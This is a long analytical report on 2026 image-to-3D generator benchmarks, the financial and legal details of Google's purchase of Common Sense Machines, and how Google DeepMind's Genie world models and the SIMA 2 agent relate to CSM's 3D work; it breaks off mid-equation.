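By 2026, developers were putting more effort into the later stages of making an asset. Wang and colleagues built AssetGen to produce a mesh of about 23,000 polygons with a UV map, a texture and a baked normal map. It takes about 30 seconds on Nvidia H100 chips, or 14 seconds in a faster version called Flash. On one test object, changes to the networks, graphics code and scheduling cut the combined time for the shape and texture stages from 221 seconds to 30.

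The evaluation avoided the main weakness of 3D Arena. Artists supplied 195 pictures, and the judges inspected each finished mesh, including its wireframe and UV layout, without knowing which system had made it. The judges gave marks from 1 to 5. The geometry mark included separate scores for topology and the UV map.

| System | General | Geometry | Texture | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
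| AssetGen | 2.80 | 2.96 | 2.68 | 30 s |
| AssetGen Flash | 2.63 | 2.88 | 2.55 | 14 s |
| Commercial Model A | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.58 | 180 s |

AssetGen narrowly came first in every category, but no system's mark reached 3, the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues don't say how the judges would have marked an artist's mesh, so it is hard to know how far the systems fell short of one. They say that AssetGen doesn't enforce clean topology and that characters may still need retopology before rigging. The times are only roughly comparable, because the commercial figure comes from a public website and may include waiting in a queue.

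Commercial Model B reproduced shapes more accurately than AssetGen and did much better on hands, scoring 0.95 for the right number of fingers compared with AssetGen's 0.78.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, compared its own generator with named competitors in *Seed3D 2.0* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 60 people with a background in 3D modelling and assigned 15 of them to each comparison, using about 200 pictures. The judges preferred Seed3D 2.0's textured objects to those of Hunyuan3D-3.1 in 69 percent of cases and to those of Rodin Gen2, a commercial generator, in 90 percent. Without textures, they preferred Seed3D 2.0's objects to Hunyuan3D-3.1's in 55 percent of cases. Gu and colleagues class Hunyuan3D-3.1 as a commercial model, so by then Tencent was selling some generators as well as giving others away.

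A generator can do well on a single picture and still be inconsistent when it sees the same object from other angles. *Cyc3D* (2026) describes a test that has a generator make a 3D model, renders the model from a slightly different angle, gives that picture back to the generator and repeats the process around the object. A consistent generator should produce the same object each time. Hunyuan3D and Tripo v3.1, a commercial model, came first or second on nearly all of the benchmark's other measures but scored only 47.1 and 45.6 out of 100, respectively, on this one.

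Researchers still lack a good automatic replacement for human judges. In *DB-3DME*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked AI models that can read images to rate the geometry of 2,619 meshes on a scale from 1 to 3. The best model gave the same rating as people 44.5 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for uniform random guessing. Some of the researchers work at Roblox, whose Cube 3D generator is unrelated to CSM's Cube. In *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) also note that there is no agreed way to compare two generated meshes without people.

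### The leaderboard of August 2026

Top 3D AI, another site where visitors compare anonymous objects, has a more recent public ranking. Sloyd's *Best AI 3D Model Generator 2026* gives the site's standings on 3 August 2026, after 186,939 votes. Tripo v3.1 was first with 1042 points, followed by Hitem3D v2.0 with 1025 and Sloyd's own generator with 1015. Meshy 6 was eighth with 1004.

These ratings can't be compared with those on 3D Arena, because Top 3D AI resets every system to 1000 at the start of each season. The reset may also explain why Tripo v3.1 had only 1042 points despite winning 88.6 percent of its contests. A system with 1042 points should beat an opponent with 1000 only 56 percent of the time, and one that keeps winning 88.6 percent should eventually be rated about 356 points above its average opponent. Tripo v3.1 had most likely played too few contests since the reset for its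 rating to reflect its win rate, in which case its real lead was larger than 17 points.

The site's independence is also questionable. Its Product Hunt listing, *Top 3D AI*, includes the promise "No sponsors". Yet 3D AI Studio, which sells access to many of the ranked generators, displays an endorsement from the site's founder, Stefan Vaskevich, and offers a discount to visitors from the leaderboard. There is no evidence that this affected the votes. Sloyd, which published the standings, also had a product in third place.

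Tripo's first place fits its strong showing in *Cyc3D*. Tripo AI's *The Teapot Test, Reimagined* (2026), a sponsored article on the blog of SIGGRAPH, a major computer graphics conference, presents usable meshes as the field's next goal. Tripo says in the article that its P1.0 model produces meshes in seconds that developers can use without manual cleanup, and that its H3.1 model aims for maximum detail, but it gives no measurements. Tripo had also released more than 30 open-source projects since 2024, giving away part of its technology while selling its best models.

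### Whether CSM could have kept its lead

A small company with a closed model could probably lead in visual quality for some months, but not for years. TripoSR was a strong model when CSM tested Cube against it in March 2024, but in May 2025 it ranked 17th of 19 on 3D Arena. Cube had only a slight advantage that month over TRELLIS, which anyone could download for free.

Computing costs alone would not have kept CSM from competing. Lai and colleagues trained a LATTICE model with 2 billion parameters in under 24 hours on 64 GPUs, which is less than 1,536 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to less than $5,000. A startup could afford a single training run of this kind, though it would also have to pay for the many experiments that fail.

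Data is a more serious obstacle. In *Hunyuan3D-Buffalo 1.0* (2026), Tencent compared versions of a text-to-3D model trained on different amounts of data. People preferred the version trained on 50 million samples 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent for 15 million samples and 8.4 percent for 3 million. Choosing SAM 3D's 3.14 million shapes, at about 80 seconds each, takes nearly 70,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 35 people. CSM's whole staff of about twelve would have needed almost three years for that step alone.

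CSM could have built on the free models, as it had with SAM 2. Yang, Fang and colleagues at Huawei and two Chinese universities did so in *SUPRA-TEX* (2026), using only public data to improve the textures of an open system based on TRELLIS.2, the successor to TRELLIS. An image model first estimates the colour and material of everything visible in the picture. The software projects these estimates onto the mesh and keeps them as a fixed reference while a 3D generator fills in the rest, so the lettering on a box stays readable. When the system was also given a computer-generated picture of the back, its results matched or beat leading commercial systems in the team's own comparisons. But the team released its code and trained models, so CSM's competitors could use them too.

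A company can also compete on convenience. According to Sorceress' *Rank the Best Image to 3D Model AI (Six-Model Test)*, running TRELLIS.2 or Hunyuan3D-2.1 at home requires a graphics card with 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory and a forty-minute installation. Many artists would rather pay for a service, but prices are low. The first seven generators in Sloyd's table cost between 26 and 83 cents per object, which leaves little room to charge more for slightly better quality.

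CSM's best chance was probably in making meshes usable after they were generated. Meshes still needed better topology in 2026, and CSM had already built tools for UV maps, separate parts and Blender. Tripo's success suggests a specialist could still compete with Meta and Tencent, although Tripo was also pursuing usable meshes.

It is unknown how good Cube was by the time of the sale. Chen and colleagues did not score it against SAM 3D, Gu and colleagues did not test it in 2026, and the AssetGen and LATTICE studies don't name their commercial rivals.

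## The sale to Google in January 2026

Google, CSM's law firm and one of CSM's first investors have all confirmed the sale, but none has published the price. Most of the other details come from a single report in The Information, a subscription technology news site, and from outlets that summarised it.

According to AI CERTs, a Google spokesperson confirmed the purchase to The Information. GMT8 Press, apparently summarising the same report, adds that the spokesperson said the deal had closed that week but did not disclose the amount. Gunderson Dettmer announced on 27 January 2026 that it had represented CSM in the sale. Glasswing Ventures, which had backed CSM, wrote that Google acquired the company in January as part of its continued investment in image generation and multimodal AI (models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and pictures).

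The law firm and the investor were both directly involved with CSM, so the sale isn't in doubt. It is less certain that the team was joining Google DeepMind. Gunderson Dettmer names only Google as the buyer, and the DeepMind claim comes from The Information, as relayed by The Decoder.

GMT8 Press also calls Kulkarni one of CSM's "co-CEOs", probably a mistake for "co-founder and CEO". CSM called him "our CEO" in March 2025, and the GMT8 Press article misspells his first name.

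### Conflicting dates and headcounts

AI CERTs dates the purchase to 24 January, while *Google Escalates the AI Arms Race* (2026) says Google confirmed it on 26 January. Neither gives a source for its date. The 24th was a Saturday, an unusual day to close a sale, so it may be the date of a news story. The second article also wrongly describes Google's deal with Hume AI, a voice startup, as an investment. Google licensed Hume's technology and hired some of its staff. The safest conclusion is that the sale closed in late January, no later than the 27th, when the law firm announced it.

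The figure of about twelve employees comes from LinkedIn, according to GMT8 Press. LinkedIn counts the people who list a company as their employer, which can include part-time staff and people who have left without updating their profiles. *Google Bolsters Gemini with 3D Imaging, Emotional Voice AI, and Japan Investment* gives a headcount of five without citing a source. Twelve is the better figure, but it is approximate and doesn't show how many people accepted jobs at Google. AI CERTs writes that roughly a dozen employees will join DeepMind, but it may have assumed that everyone in the LinkedIn count would move.

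### The business Google bought

CSM sold subscriptions to Cube. In May 2025, Common Sense Machines' *Virtual Machines with 3D Common Sense* listed four plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkerer | Free | 10 in total | Anyone may reuse the user's objects if they give credit |
| Maker | $20 | 100 a month | Objects are private and belong to the customer |
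| Creative Pro | $60 | 400 a month | Adds priority support and mentoring from CSM's artists |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Unlimited generations | Adds automatic retopology and custom models |

One credit covered about one generation, so an object cost roughly 20 cents on the Maker plan and 15 cents on Creative Pro. That is less than the 26 to 83 cents the leading generators charged in August 2026, though CSM's prices are more than a year older and the services may count generations differently. CSM reserved automatic retopology, which was probably most useful to game studios, for customers who negotiated a contract.

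CSM did not publish its revenue or its number of subscribers. As a rough estimate, if each of twelve employees cost $200,000 a year, the payroll was $2.4 million. Covering it would have taken 10,000 Maker subscribers at $240 a year, or about 3,300 Creative Pro subscribers at $720 a year, not counting the cost of running the models. A few large contracts could have replaced thousands of subscribers, which may be why CSM also offered to develop custom models.

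CSM named the furniture-software company 3D Cloud and the puzzle-game developer Cosmic Lounge as business customers in March 2025. Cosmic Lounge wanted to automate model-making so that its staff could spend more time designing games and attracting players. CSM also marketed Cube to industrial customers for 3D printing, simulation and synthetic data, so it kept part of its original plan for CommonSim-1.

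Before the sale, CSM already rented computing power from Google Cloud to run its platform, and it planned to show its products at Google's Next conference in 2025. Using Google Cloud may have made it easier to move Cube's software into Google, but many startups do the same without being acquired by Google.

Four of CSM's individual investors had connections to Alphabet. The company listed Intel Capital, Glasswing Ventures, Toyota Ventures, AI Grant, Tirta Ventures, Blindspot Ventures and a16z Speedrun, a startup programme run by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, as investors. It also named ten individuals, including LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and the former Microsoft executive Harry Shum. Two of the ten, Oriol Vinyals and Vlad Mnih, were researchers at Google DeepMind. Two others were Emo Todorov, whose physics simulator, MuJoCo, DeepMind bought in 2021, and Dileep George, who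 joined DeepMind after another Alphabet company bought his robotics startup, Vicarious, in 2022.

Kulkarni had also worked at DeepMind, so people there probably knew CSM well before the sale. There is no evidence that any of these investors took part in the negotiations.

### The $10 million and the $15 million

Ben's Bites' *Google acquires Common Sense Machines*, which credits The Information, says CSM was "last valued at $15M". GMT8 Press gives the same valuation and says CSM had received $10 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz. Neither says that CSM raised the $10 million all at once.

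If it did, the investors bought an unusually large share of the company. A startup's *post-money valuation* is what the company is worth, at the price the new investors pay per share, once their money is in the bank. Investors who put in an amount $I$ at a post-money valuation $V$ own the fraction

$$\frac{I}{V} = \frac{10}{15} \approx 67\%$$

or two thirds. If $15 million was instead the *pre-money valuation*, meaning the value before the new money arrived, then the company was worth $25 million afterwards and the investors owned 10/25, or 40 percent. Investors in a young startup more often take around a fifth in one round, because founders who own very little have less reason to stay.

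The $10 million is therefore more likely a total from several rounds. CSM's long list of backers is further evidence of this, since such different funds and startup programmes seldom all invest in the same round.

But splitting the money into rounds doesn't lower the investors' total stake unless the share price fell at some point. Suppose CSM raised $7 million in earlier rounds and then $3 million at a post-money valuation of $15 million. The newest investors own 3/15, or 20 percent, which is normal. If the earlier investors' shares are still worth at least the $7 million they paid, those investors own at least 7/15, or 47 percent. Together, the investors own at least two thirds of the company.

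The two figures may come from different dates. CSM could have sold $3 million of shares at a valuation of $15 million in an early round, some years before Google bought it, then raised the other $7 million through *SAFEs* (simple agreements for future equity). An investor who signs a SAFE pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price, so the investment doesn't produce a new valuation until then. Startup programmes often invest this way, and at least two, a16z Speedrun and AI Grant, backed CSM.

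*Google Bolsters Gemini with 3D Imaging, Emotional Voice AI, and Japan Investment* reports that CSM raised $12 million, all of it seed money (a startup's earliest investment), but gives no source. A larger sum would make the $15 million valuation even harder to explain.

Neither figure shows what Google paid. A valuation reflects what one group of investors agreed to pay for some of the shares on one date. A buyer may have different plans for the company and may or may not face rival bidders. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, notes that the chip company Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a rival chip designer, and take on its key staff. Groq had raised money at a valuation of $7 billion a few months earlier. Struggling startups, however, often sell for less than their last valuation.

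Even the total price would not show how much each person received. Venture investors usually hold *preferred shares*, which let them take their money back before the founders and staff receive anything. In a common version, they choose between getting that money back and taking their percentage of the price. CSM's actual terms are unknown, so the table assumes that investors put in $10 million and own half the company.

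| Sale price | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $8 million | Nothing |
| $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $30 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| $60 million | $30 million | $30 million |

If the sale price was low, the people Google wanted to hire would have received little from their shares. In such cases, buyers often offer separate pay packages to employees who stay, and a reported price may or may not include them. Gunderson Dettmer's team for the sale included two lawyers who specialise in executive pay, but law firms assign such specialists to most startup sales.

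### Why the terms could stay private

CSM was a private company, so it had to disclose the terms to its shareholders but not to the public. Alphabet is publicly traded and has stricter duties. The main test under US securities law is whether a fact is *material*. The Supreme Court has held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

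CSM was tiny compared with Alphabet. Alphabet's 2024 revenue was about $350 billion, so it took in the equivalent of CSM's last known valuation about every 23 minutes. Even a price of $500 million, more than thirty times that valuation, would have equalled only about half a day's revenue.

US public companies must also file a notice, Form 8-K, when they complete a purchase worth more than roughly a tenth of their total assets. Alphabet had assets of about $450 billion at the end of 2024, so its threshold would be around $45 billion.

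Companies often publish the price of smaller deals anyway. Google and the security company Wiz made their $32 billion cash price public as soon as they agreed on it, according to a March 2025 briefing in The Information's *Google Creates Strike Team to Improve Coding Models*. Evans gives a price of $4.75 billion for Intersect, an energy company that Alphabet agreed to buy in December 2025. He also mentions that Meta bought Manus, which makes AI research agents, in a much larger deal than CSM's, for an undisclosed sum that was apparently more than $2 billion.

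Competition law did not require publication either. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large mergers and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. The notification threshold was $126.4 million in January 2026, before the FTC's annual adjustment took effect in February.

Even if Google did not notify the regulators, it may have paid more than $126.4 million for CSM. Deals worth between $126.4 million and $505.8 million require notification only if the companies themselves are large enough. Google was, but a software company being bought generally needed at least $25.3 million in assets, or a much higher figure in annual sales. CSM had raised about $10 million since 2020, so it is unlikely to have had that much in assets. Google could therefore probably have paid up to $505.8 million without notifying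 the regulators.

A filing would not have made the price public, because the law requires the agencies to keep merger filings confidential. They can investigate a deal even without a filing, but there is no sign that they investigated this one.

### Buying a company, licensing its technology or taking a stake

The week it bought CSM, Google also licensed technology from Hume AI, hired some of Hume's staff, and invested in Sakana AI.

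| | Purchase: CSM | Licence-and-hire deal: Hume AI | Minority stake: Sakana AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Google | Hume's existing shareholders | Mostly other shareholders |
| Technology | Normally everything the company owned | Non-exclusive rights to certain technologies | Stays with Sakana, which also uses Google's models |
| Staff | Team reportedly joins DeepMind | Chief executive and around seven engineers join DeepMind | Stay at Sakana |
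| Company afterwards | Under Google's control | Continues independently | Continues independently |

A buyer of a whole company normally gets its code, trained models, data, patents and customer contracts, along with its debts and any lawsuits against it. Buyers can avoid some of those liabilities by buying selected assets instead of the company's shares. Gunderson Dettmer calls the CSM deal an "acquisition" without saying which kind it was. Either way, Google can stop competitors from using what it bought. Employees are free to resign, so buyers usually negotiate separately with the most important ones.

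Hume makes models that recognise emotion in a person's voice. Google wanted Hume's staff to improve the voice features of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, according to Wired's reporting, which The Decoder summarises. The Decoder describes the arrangement as a covert takeover. Google's rights are non-exclusive, so Hume can license the same technology to other companies. Hume expected $100 million in revenue in 2026, so its investors still owned a potentially valuable business, though without its chief executive, Alan Cowen.

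Google had made a similar arrangement with the chatbot company Character.AI. According to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, it hired the company's founders and other employees and paid an undisclosed sum for non-exclusive rights to its technology. Microsoft had recently done much the same with the AI startup Inflection, and Amazon with Adept.

Google's investment in Sakana, a Tokyo startup valued at $2.5 billion, gave it a share of any future profits and a partner in Japan. Sakana planned to combine Google's models with its own systems, including the AI Scientist, and to build products for banks and government agencies. The Decoder suggests that the partnership could help Google catch up with OpenAI in the Japanese market. Sakana's founders, two of whom had worked at Google, stayed at the startup.

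Google used the licence-and-hire structure again later in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reports that DeepMind agreed in May to pay Contextual AI roughly $100 million, license its technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, including the chief executive, Douwe Kiela.

The amounts under discussion in August were much larger. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), citing a Business Insider report based on four anonymous sources, says Google was in talks with Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents. Google was considering paying about $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence and some of the startup's specialists, mainly to improve Google's coding models. Earlier in the year, Mechanize had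 announced that it had raised money at a $500 million valuation.

A common explanation for licence-and-hire deals is that they avoid merger review. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't count as buying an asset under the notification rules, and neither does hiring people. Avoiding review could matter for a $1.5 billion payment, but it explains less about Contextual, because $100 million was already below the January threshold. Google may simply not have wanted Contextual's customers, debts and remaining staff.

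Contextual's deal also gives a rough idea of what Google was willing to pay for researchers, but it is a weak basis for estimating CSM's price. The $100 million payment also covered a licence, the two groups had different skills, and not everyone at CSM was necessarily a researcher. If the whole payment had been for hiring 20 people, it would come to $5 million each, or a little less if there were more of them. At that rate, CSM's dozen employees would have cost $60 million, four times the startup's last known valuation.

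### Did Google want the people or the technology?

Google appears to have bought CSM mainly to hire its staff. The team was small and reportedly joined a research laboratory rather than a division that sells software to artists. CSM's chief executive had previously worked at that laboratory. CSM also had no obvious business on the scale of Hume's, and Google already had so many customers that it had little need for a few thousand subscribers at $20 a month.

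Google could also have built its own generator like Cube, as Tencent, Microsoft and Meta had done, but the experience of CSM's engineers was harder to copy. They had spent five years learning which methods fail on a robot's arm or a chair's legs. Since CSM apparently never published Cube's design, hiring the engineers was the most direct way to get that knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that the technology also mattered. In the same week, Google hired the startup Hume's leader and engineers without buying the company, but it bought CSM outright. The purchase gave Google CSM's code and trained models and let it keep them from competitors. The code included tools for finishing meshes, which had fewer free substitutes than CSM's generator. Glasswing tied the sale to Google's work on multimodal models and image generation, which also fits a purchase of technology, though an investor has an interest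 in making a sale look like a success for the product it funded.

CSM's data might also have been valuable, because 3D training examples are scarce, but Google's rights to it were probably limited. Paying customers owned the objects they made, so buying CSM did not automatically allow Google to train models on them. Anyone could reuse free users' objects with attribution, but each free user got only ten credits, so a large collection would have required a great many users. The recordings of artists at work that CSM planned in 2024 would have been more unusual, but CSM never said how many it collected.

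Google might well have chosen to buy CSM rather than take a licence even if it wanted only the staff, so the purchase is limited evidence that it wanted anything more. If Kulkarni and most of a dozen colleagues had left CSM, its investors would have owned a product with almost nobody to maintain it, so they had good reason to prefer a full sale. Hume, by contrast, had a business that could continue without its chief executive. Google had little reason to object to a purchase, since buying a company as small as CSM probably required no merger filing.

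Google therefore seems more likely to have bought Common Sense Machines mainly to hire its staff, with the technology as a useful addition. A Google product built on Cube's code or models would be the most important evidence against this.

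## Google DeepMind's 3D and world-model work after the sale

By early December 2026, no known Google product was built on Cube. The clearest sign of CSM at Google was in the credits for Genie 4, a world model that Google DeepMind announced in October 2026. The credits listed Tejas Kulkarni seventh among around ninety core contributors.

### Cube and its users' files

On 15 January 2026, shortly before the sale, CSM's website still invited visitors to start for free or book a demo, as a stored copy of Common Sense Machines' *Halloween Challenge* shows. It is unclear what then happened to Cube, its API (the interface that let other companies' software use it) or the objects in users' accounts. There is no known closure notice, but under Common Sense Machines' *Terms & Conditions* (2024), CSM could discontinue the service at any time without notice or liability, and it advised users to keep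 their own copies of everything they uploaded or made. Google has closed a 3D service before, shutting Poly, a library where people shared 3D models, in 2021.

The same terms governed what CSM could do with users' data. If a user uploaded a photograph of a chair, they kept the copyright in the photograph and owned the 3D chair that Cube made from it. CSM received an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to store and copy the photograph to provide the service. It could also use the 3D chair, and any data it generated from the photograph, to "improve and enhance the Service". CSM could transfer all these rights to another company without telling the user or asking for consent. The transfer clause is broad enough to cover a sale of the company, though it doesn't mention one.

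Google may therefore have received the rights along with the company, but they were limited to the "Service", which the terms define as CSM's website and related applications. Retraining Cube on the chair clearly fits that purpose, but training Genie on it is much harder to justify. Google could have rewritten the terms, but existing users were entitled to 30 days' notice of a material change. A separate privacy policy covered personal information. It isn't known whether Google has used any of the uploads or models.

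The terms also contain a surprise about Cube. By May 2025, the "Turbo" and "Base" models that CSM offered to everyone except enterprise customers incorporated Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0, the open-weight generator that ranked seventh on 3D Arena. Anyone who distributed a chair made with them had to include a copy of Tencent's licence. Enterprise customers got CSM's own technology, without that condition. (The terms are dated September 2024, but Tencent released Hunyuan3D 2.0 only in January 2025, so CSM must have edited them later.)

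So at least part of the generator that ordinary subscribers used did not belong to CSM. CSM may have modified Tencent's model heavily, and its 3D Arena entry may have come from a different model, since that entry was a splat and rated 107 points higher than Hunyuan3D-2. But Google could have downloaded Tencent's model without buying CSM, so Cube's public version is a weak reason for the purchase.

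### The staff

At least one CSM employee, Reuben Feinman, has confirmed a move to Google DeepMind. Feinman's personal website lists a current job as a research scientist there and a previous one as CSM's lead deep learning scientist. A copy of the site from March 2026 already listed both jobs. This is better evidence than the press report that the team was joining DeepMind, but it covers only Feinman.

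An older version of the site also helps to fill the gap left by CSM's silence about Cube's design. Feinman, in *Work Experience*, lists three projects at CSM:

- diffusion transformers that generated 3D objects from images and text
- language models that generated 3D objects one token at a time
- diffusion models that drew several views of an object to create or edit its texture

A *diffusion transformer* is a diffusion model that uses a transformer to predict the noise. The token-based method probably generated meshes one token at a time, as a language model generates text. The first version of the wooden chair had 72 triangles, each with three corners and three coordinates per corner, so a model could describe it with 648 numbers, or fewer if it reused shared corners. Researchers have used this method to make meshes with cleaner topology. CSM may have used it for the automatic retopology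 it offered enterprise customers, though Feinman doesn't say so.

These skills are useful outside 3D modelling. Many video generators are also diffusion transformers, so an engineer who had trained one to generate 3D objects could move to a team working on video generation.

Kulkarni seems to have joined such a team. The credits in Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* identify people only by name, so the Kulkarni listed there could be someone else. But he is very likely CSM's co-founder, who had worked at DeepMind before and whose company's staff were reportedly moving there. After Kulkarni, the names start again at A, with Assiene, Ball and Bauer, which suggests that the first seven people had leading roles. Two of the other six, Jack Parker-Holder and Shlomi Fruchter, were already prominent members of the Genie team in 2025. Google DeepMind doesn't explain the order or describe anyone's role.

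Neither Feinman nor Max Kleiman-Weiner is in the credits. The core contributors do include Ben Poole, presumably *DreamFusion*'s first author, and Will Whitney, apparently Kulkarni's co-author on the 2015 network that learned to rotate faces and chairs. There is no sign that either worked for CSM. CSM's staff were therefore joining people at Google who already knew a great deal about generating 3D objects.

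### How Genie differs from a 3D scene

CSM's software stored objects. If $S_t$ is the state of a scene at time $t$, including every mesh and its position, a game engine updates the state after each action $a_t$ and then draws it from the camera position $c_t$:

$$S_{t+1} = \text{update}(S_t, a_t), \qquad x_t = \text{render}(S_t, c_t)$$

The engine doesn't need to keep the picture $x_t$, because it can always redraw it from the state. Even CSM's hybrid renderer kept the meshes and their positions in a scene as the basis for the generated video.

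Genie works with the pictures themselves. It generates the next one from those it has already produced and the actions the user has taken, which amounts to drawing a sample from

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t,\; a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

Google's *Project Genie*, which introduces a public prototype, contrasts exploring a static 3D snapshot with using Genie 3, which generates the path ahead as the user moves.

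When a player looks at a wooden chair, turns away for five seconds and turns back, a game engine still has the chair in its list of objects. Genie, running at 24 frames a second, has generated 120 frames without the chair and must reconstruct its appearance and position from older frames. If Genie loses the number of slats in the backrest, a chair that had four may reappear with five.

Small errors matter because there are so many frames. If each frame has an independent one in 10,000 chance of making a lasting change to the chair, the chance that the chair is still correct after $n$ frames is $0.9999^n$. That is 87 percent after a minute (1,440 frames), 24 percent after ten minutes and about 0.02 percent after an hour. In practice the errors are not independent, because a model that has drawn a fifth slat will treat it as part of the chair from then on. A stored mesh avoids this problem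 because its shape stays the same unless someone edits it.

Frame prediction also has a large advantage over stored geometry because nobody has to build anything. To put a waterfall in a game, an artist needs a mesh for the cliff and a simulation or animation for the water, as well as spray, lighting and sound. Genie has learned from examples what a waterfall looks like and can add one when the user asks.

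### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, before it bought CSM. The previous version, Genie 2, could generate an environment for no more than 20 seconds and not in real time, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. The abstract for the NeurIPS talk *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes Genie 3 as the first general world model to run in real time at 720p and a steady 24 frames a second.

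Google later connected Genie 3 to Street View, its collection of street-level photographs. Diego Rivas of the Genie team told heise online in the interview *Like 2021 with LLMs* that users kept asking for New York or their home town. Users can now start from a real place in the United States, and Genie generates what lies beyond it.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version on 27 October 2026, nine months after the sale of CSM. The new version generates sound as well as pictures, and users can change the weather, add characters or move the camera by typing while the simulation runs.

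| | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Resolution and speed | 720p, 24 frames a second | Real time; no figures published |
| Stated duration | Consistent for "minutes" | About a minute of continuous interaction |
| Sound | None | Speech, music and background sounds |
| Changes during a session | Text prompts for events | Text prompts for events, characters, camera and sound |

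The stated duration appears to have shortened. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, while Google DeepMind puts continuous interaction at around one. The figures may measure different things, because a model could keep a scene consistent for longer than its operator lets a session run. More realistic pictures and sound probably take more computing power, which would be a reason to keep sessions short.

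Gemini models give Genie 4 some help with its memory. Gemini Omni, Google's model for generating and editing video, keeps the simulation close to how the real world looks and behaves, and other Gemini models do the reasoning needed to keep it coherent. For a complicated event, a Gemini model can make a plan and revise it as the scene changes. A plan in words can record that a magician has put a peacock in a box, so the bird should still be there when the magician opens it. It is less suited to recording that the box is 1.2 metres from the wall, the kind of fact that CSM's scenes stored as a number.

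Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects and details still drift, especially in long sessions, after several complex prompts, or when the user moves around a lot. The model also has trouble with several characters acting independently in a shared world, can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and often produces legible text only if the words were in the original description.

On 28 October, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that only selected testers could use the model. Google DeepMind has since opened it to eligible subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, and to developers through the Gemini API.

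### Labelled 3D scenes as training data

CSM's most direct contribution to a model like Genie could have been training data. Genie has to learn what each action does to the picture, but ordinary videos don't record actions.

In the earlier pinhole camera example, a 1 m chair 4 m away cast an image 12.5 mm high with $f$ = 50 mm. Moving the camera forward by 1 m enlarges the image to 50 × 1 / 3 = 16.7 mm, but so does zooming in to $f$ = 66.7 mm without moving the camera. A model that learns from the video has to distinguish between the two. The background may make this possible, since the image of a 2 m door 8 m away grows by only 14 percent when the camera moves forward but by a third when it zooms. A blank wall behind the chair would provide much less information.

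In a rendered scene, the software controls the camera, so it can record the movement between each pair of frames, such as "forward, 1 metre". It can also try different actions from exactly the same frame, or move the camera around a chair and back to its starting point, where every pixel of the correct image is known. Both are nearly impossible with a real camera. Circling the chair would train Genie on the problem it still has, objects that change while the player isn't looking.

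CSM had experience with both halves of this, since CommonSim-1 had generated video from movements and supplied labelled training scenes. Cube could later fill such scenes with many different objects. The co-founder credited on Genie 4 may have done this kind of work, but he could just as well have worked on the network, the prompts or the evaluation. Google DeepMind hasn't published what Genie 4 was trained on.

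The argument against needing such data is strong. The first Genie, in 2024, learned its controls from videos of platform games with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. It did this by learning a small set of hidden actions that could explain the change from one frame to the next. Ordinary video is also far more plentiful than 3D models, and it shows how cloth, water and people move, which meshes of furniture do little to show. Training on too many rendered scenes might also make Genie's worlds look like video games, which many users don't want. Several of Google DeepMind's sample prompts for Genie 4 include instructions to avoid a "CGI" look.

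Developers can also get exact action labels from existing games, which have large worlds full of professionally made objects. Generated scenes would therefore be most useful for correcting particular weaknesses, such as poor memory for objects, and less useful as the bulk of the training data.

### Practice worlds for agents and robots

Google DeepMind has wanted worlds for training agents since before Genie 3. When it introduced Genie 2, it described the shortage of rich and varied environments as a bottleneck for agents that act in a simulated or physical world (Google DeepMind, 2024). Common Sense Machines (CSM) had a similar aim. In July 2024, its website still described a platform called "Real-to-Sim-to-Real", which the company said would enable machines to perceive and handle everyday objects.

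Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the main agent that has practised in Genie's worlds. SIMA 2 has a Gemini model at its core and plays games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of people playing, with descriptions written by people and by Gemini. After that it could improve by itself:

1. A Gemini model sets a task, such as finding a campfire.
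2. SIMA 2 looks at the current frame and presses a key.
3. The game, or Genie 3, produces the next frame, and the two continue in turn.
4. Gemini estimates how well SIMA 2 did and gives it a score.
5. The attempt and its score go into a store of experience, which trains the next version.

Genie 3 doesn't receive the agent's goal. It only simulates the result of each action, so it can't tailor the world to the goal, for example by putting a campfire where the agent looks. Google DeepMind reports that SIMA 2 found its way around these new worlds, followed instructions and improved with practice, but gives no success rate for them.

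Stored geometry would help most with the scoring. If the task is to put a cup within 5 cm of a plate, a program with access to the scene can subtract one position from the other. In Genie's world, Gemini has to judge the distance from the picture. Suppose SIMA 2 makes 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed, and that Gemini recognises 95 percent of the successes but also passes 5 percent of the failures. It passes 95 real successes and 45 failures, so almost a third of the "successes" that train the next agent are wrong. (These rates are invented. Google DeepMind hasn't published Gemini's.)

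Robots need more than positions. To lift a 300-gram cup between two fingers, a gripper has to squeeze hard enough for friction to support the cup's weight:

$$2\mu N \geq mg$$

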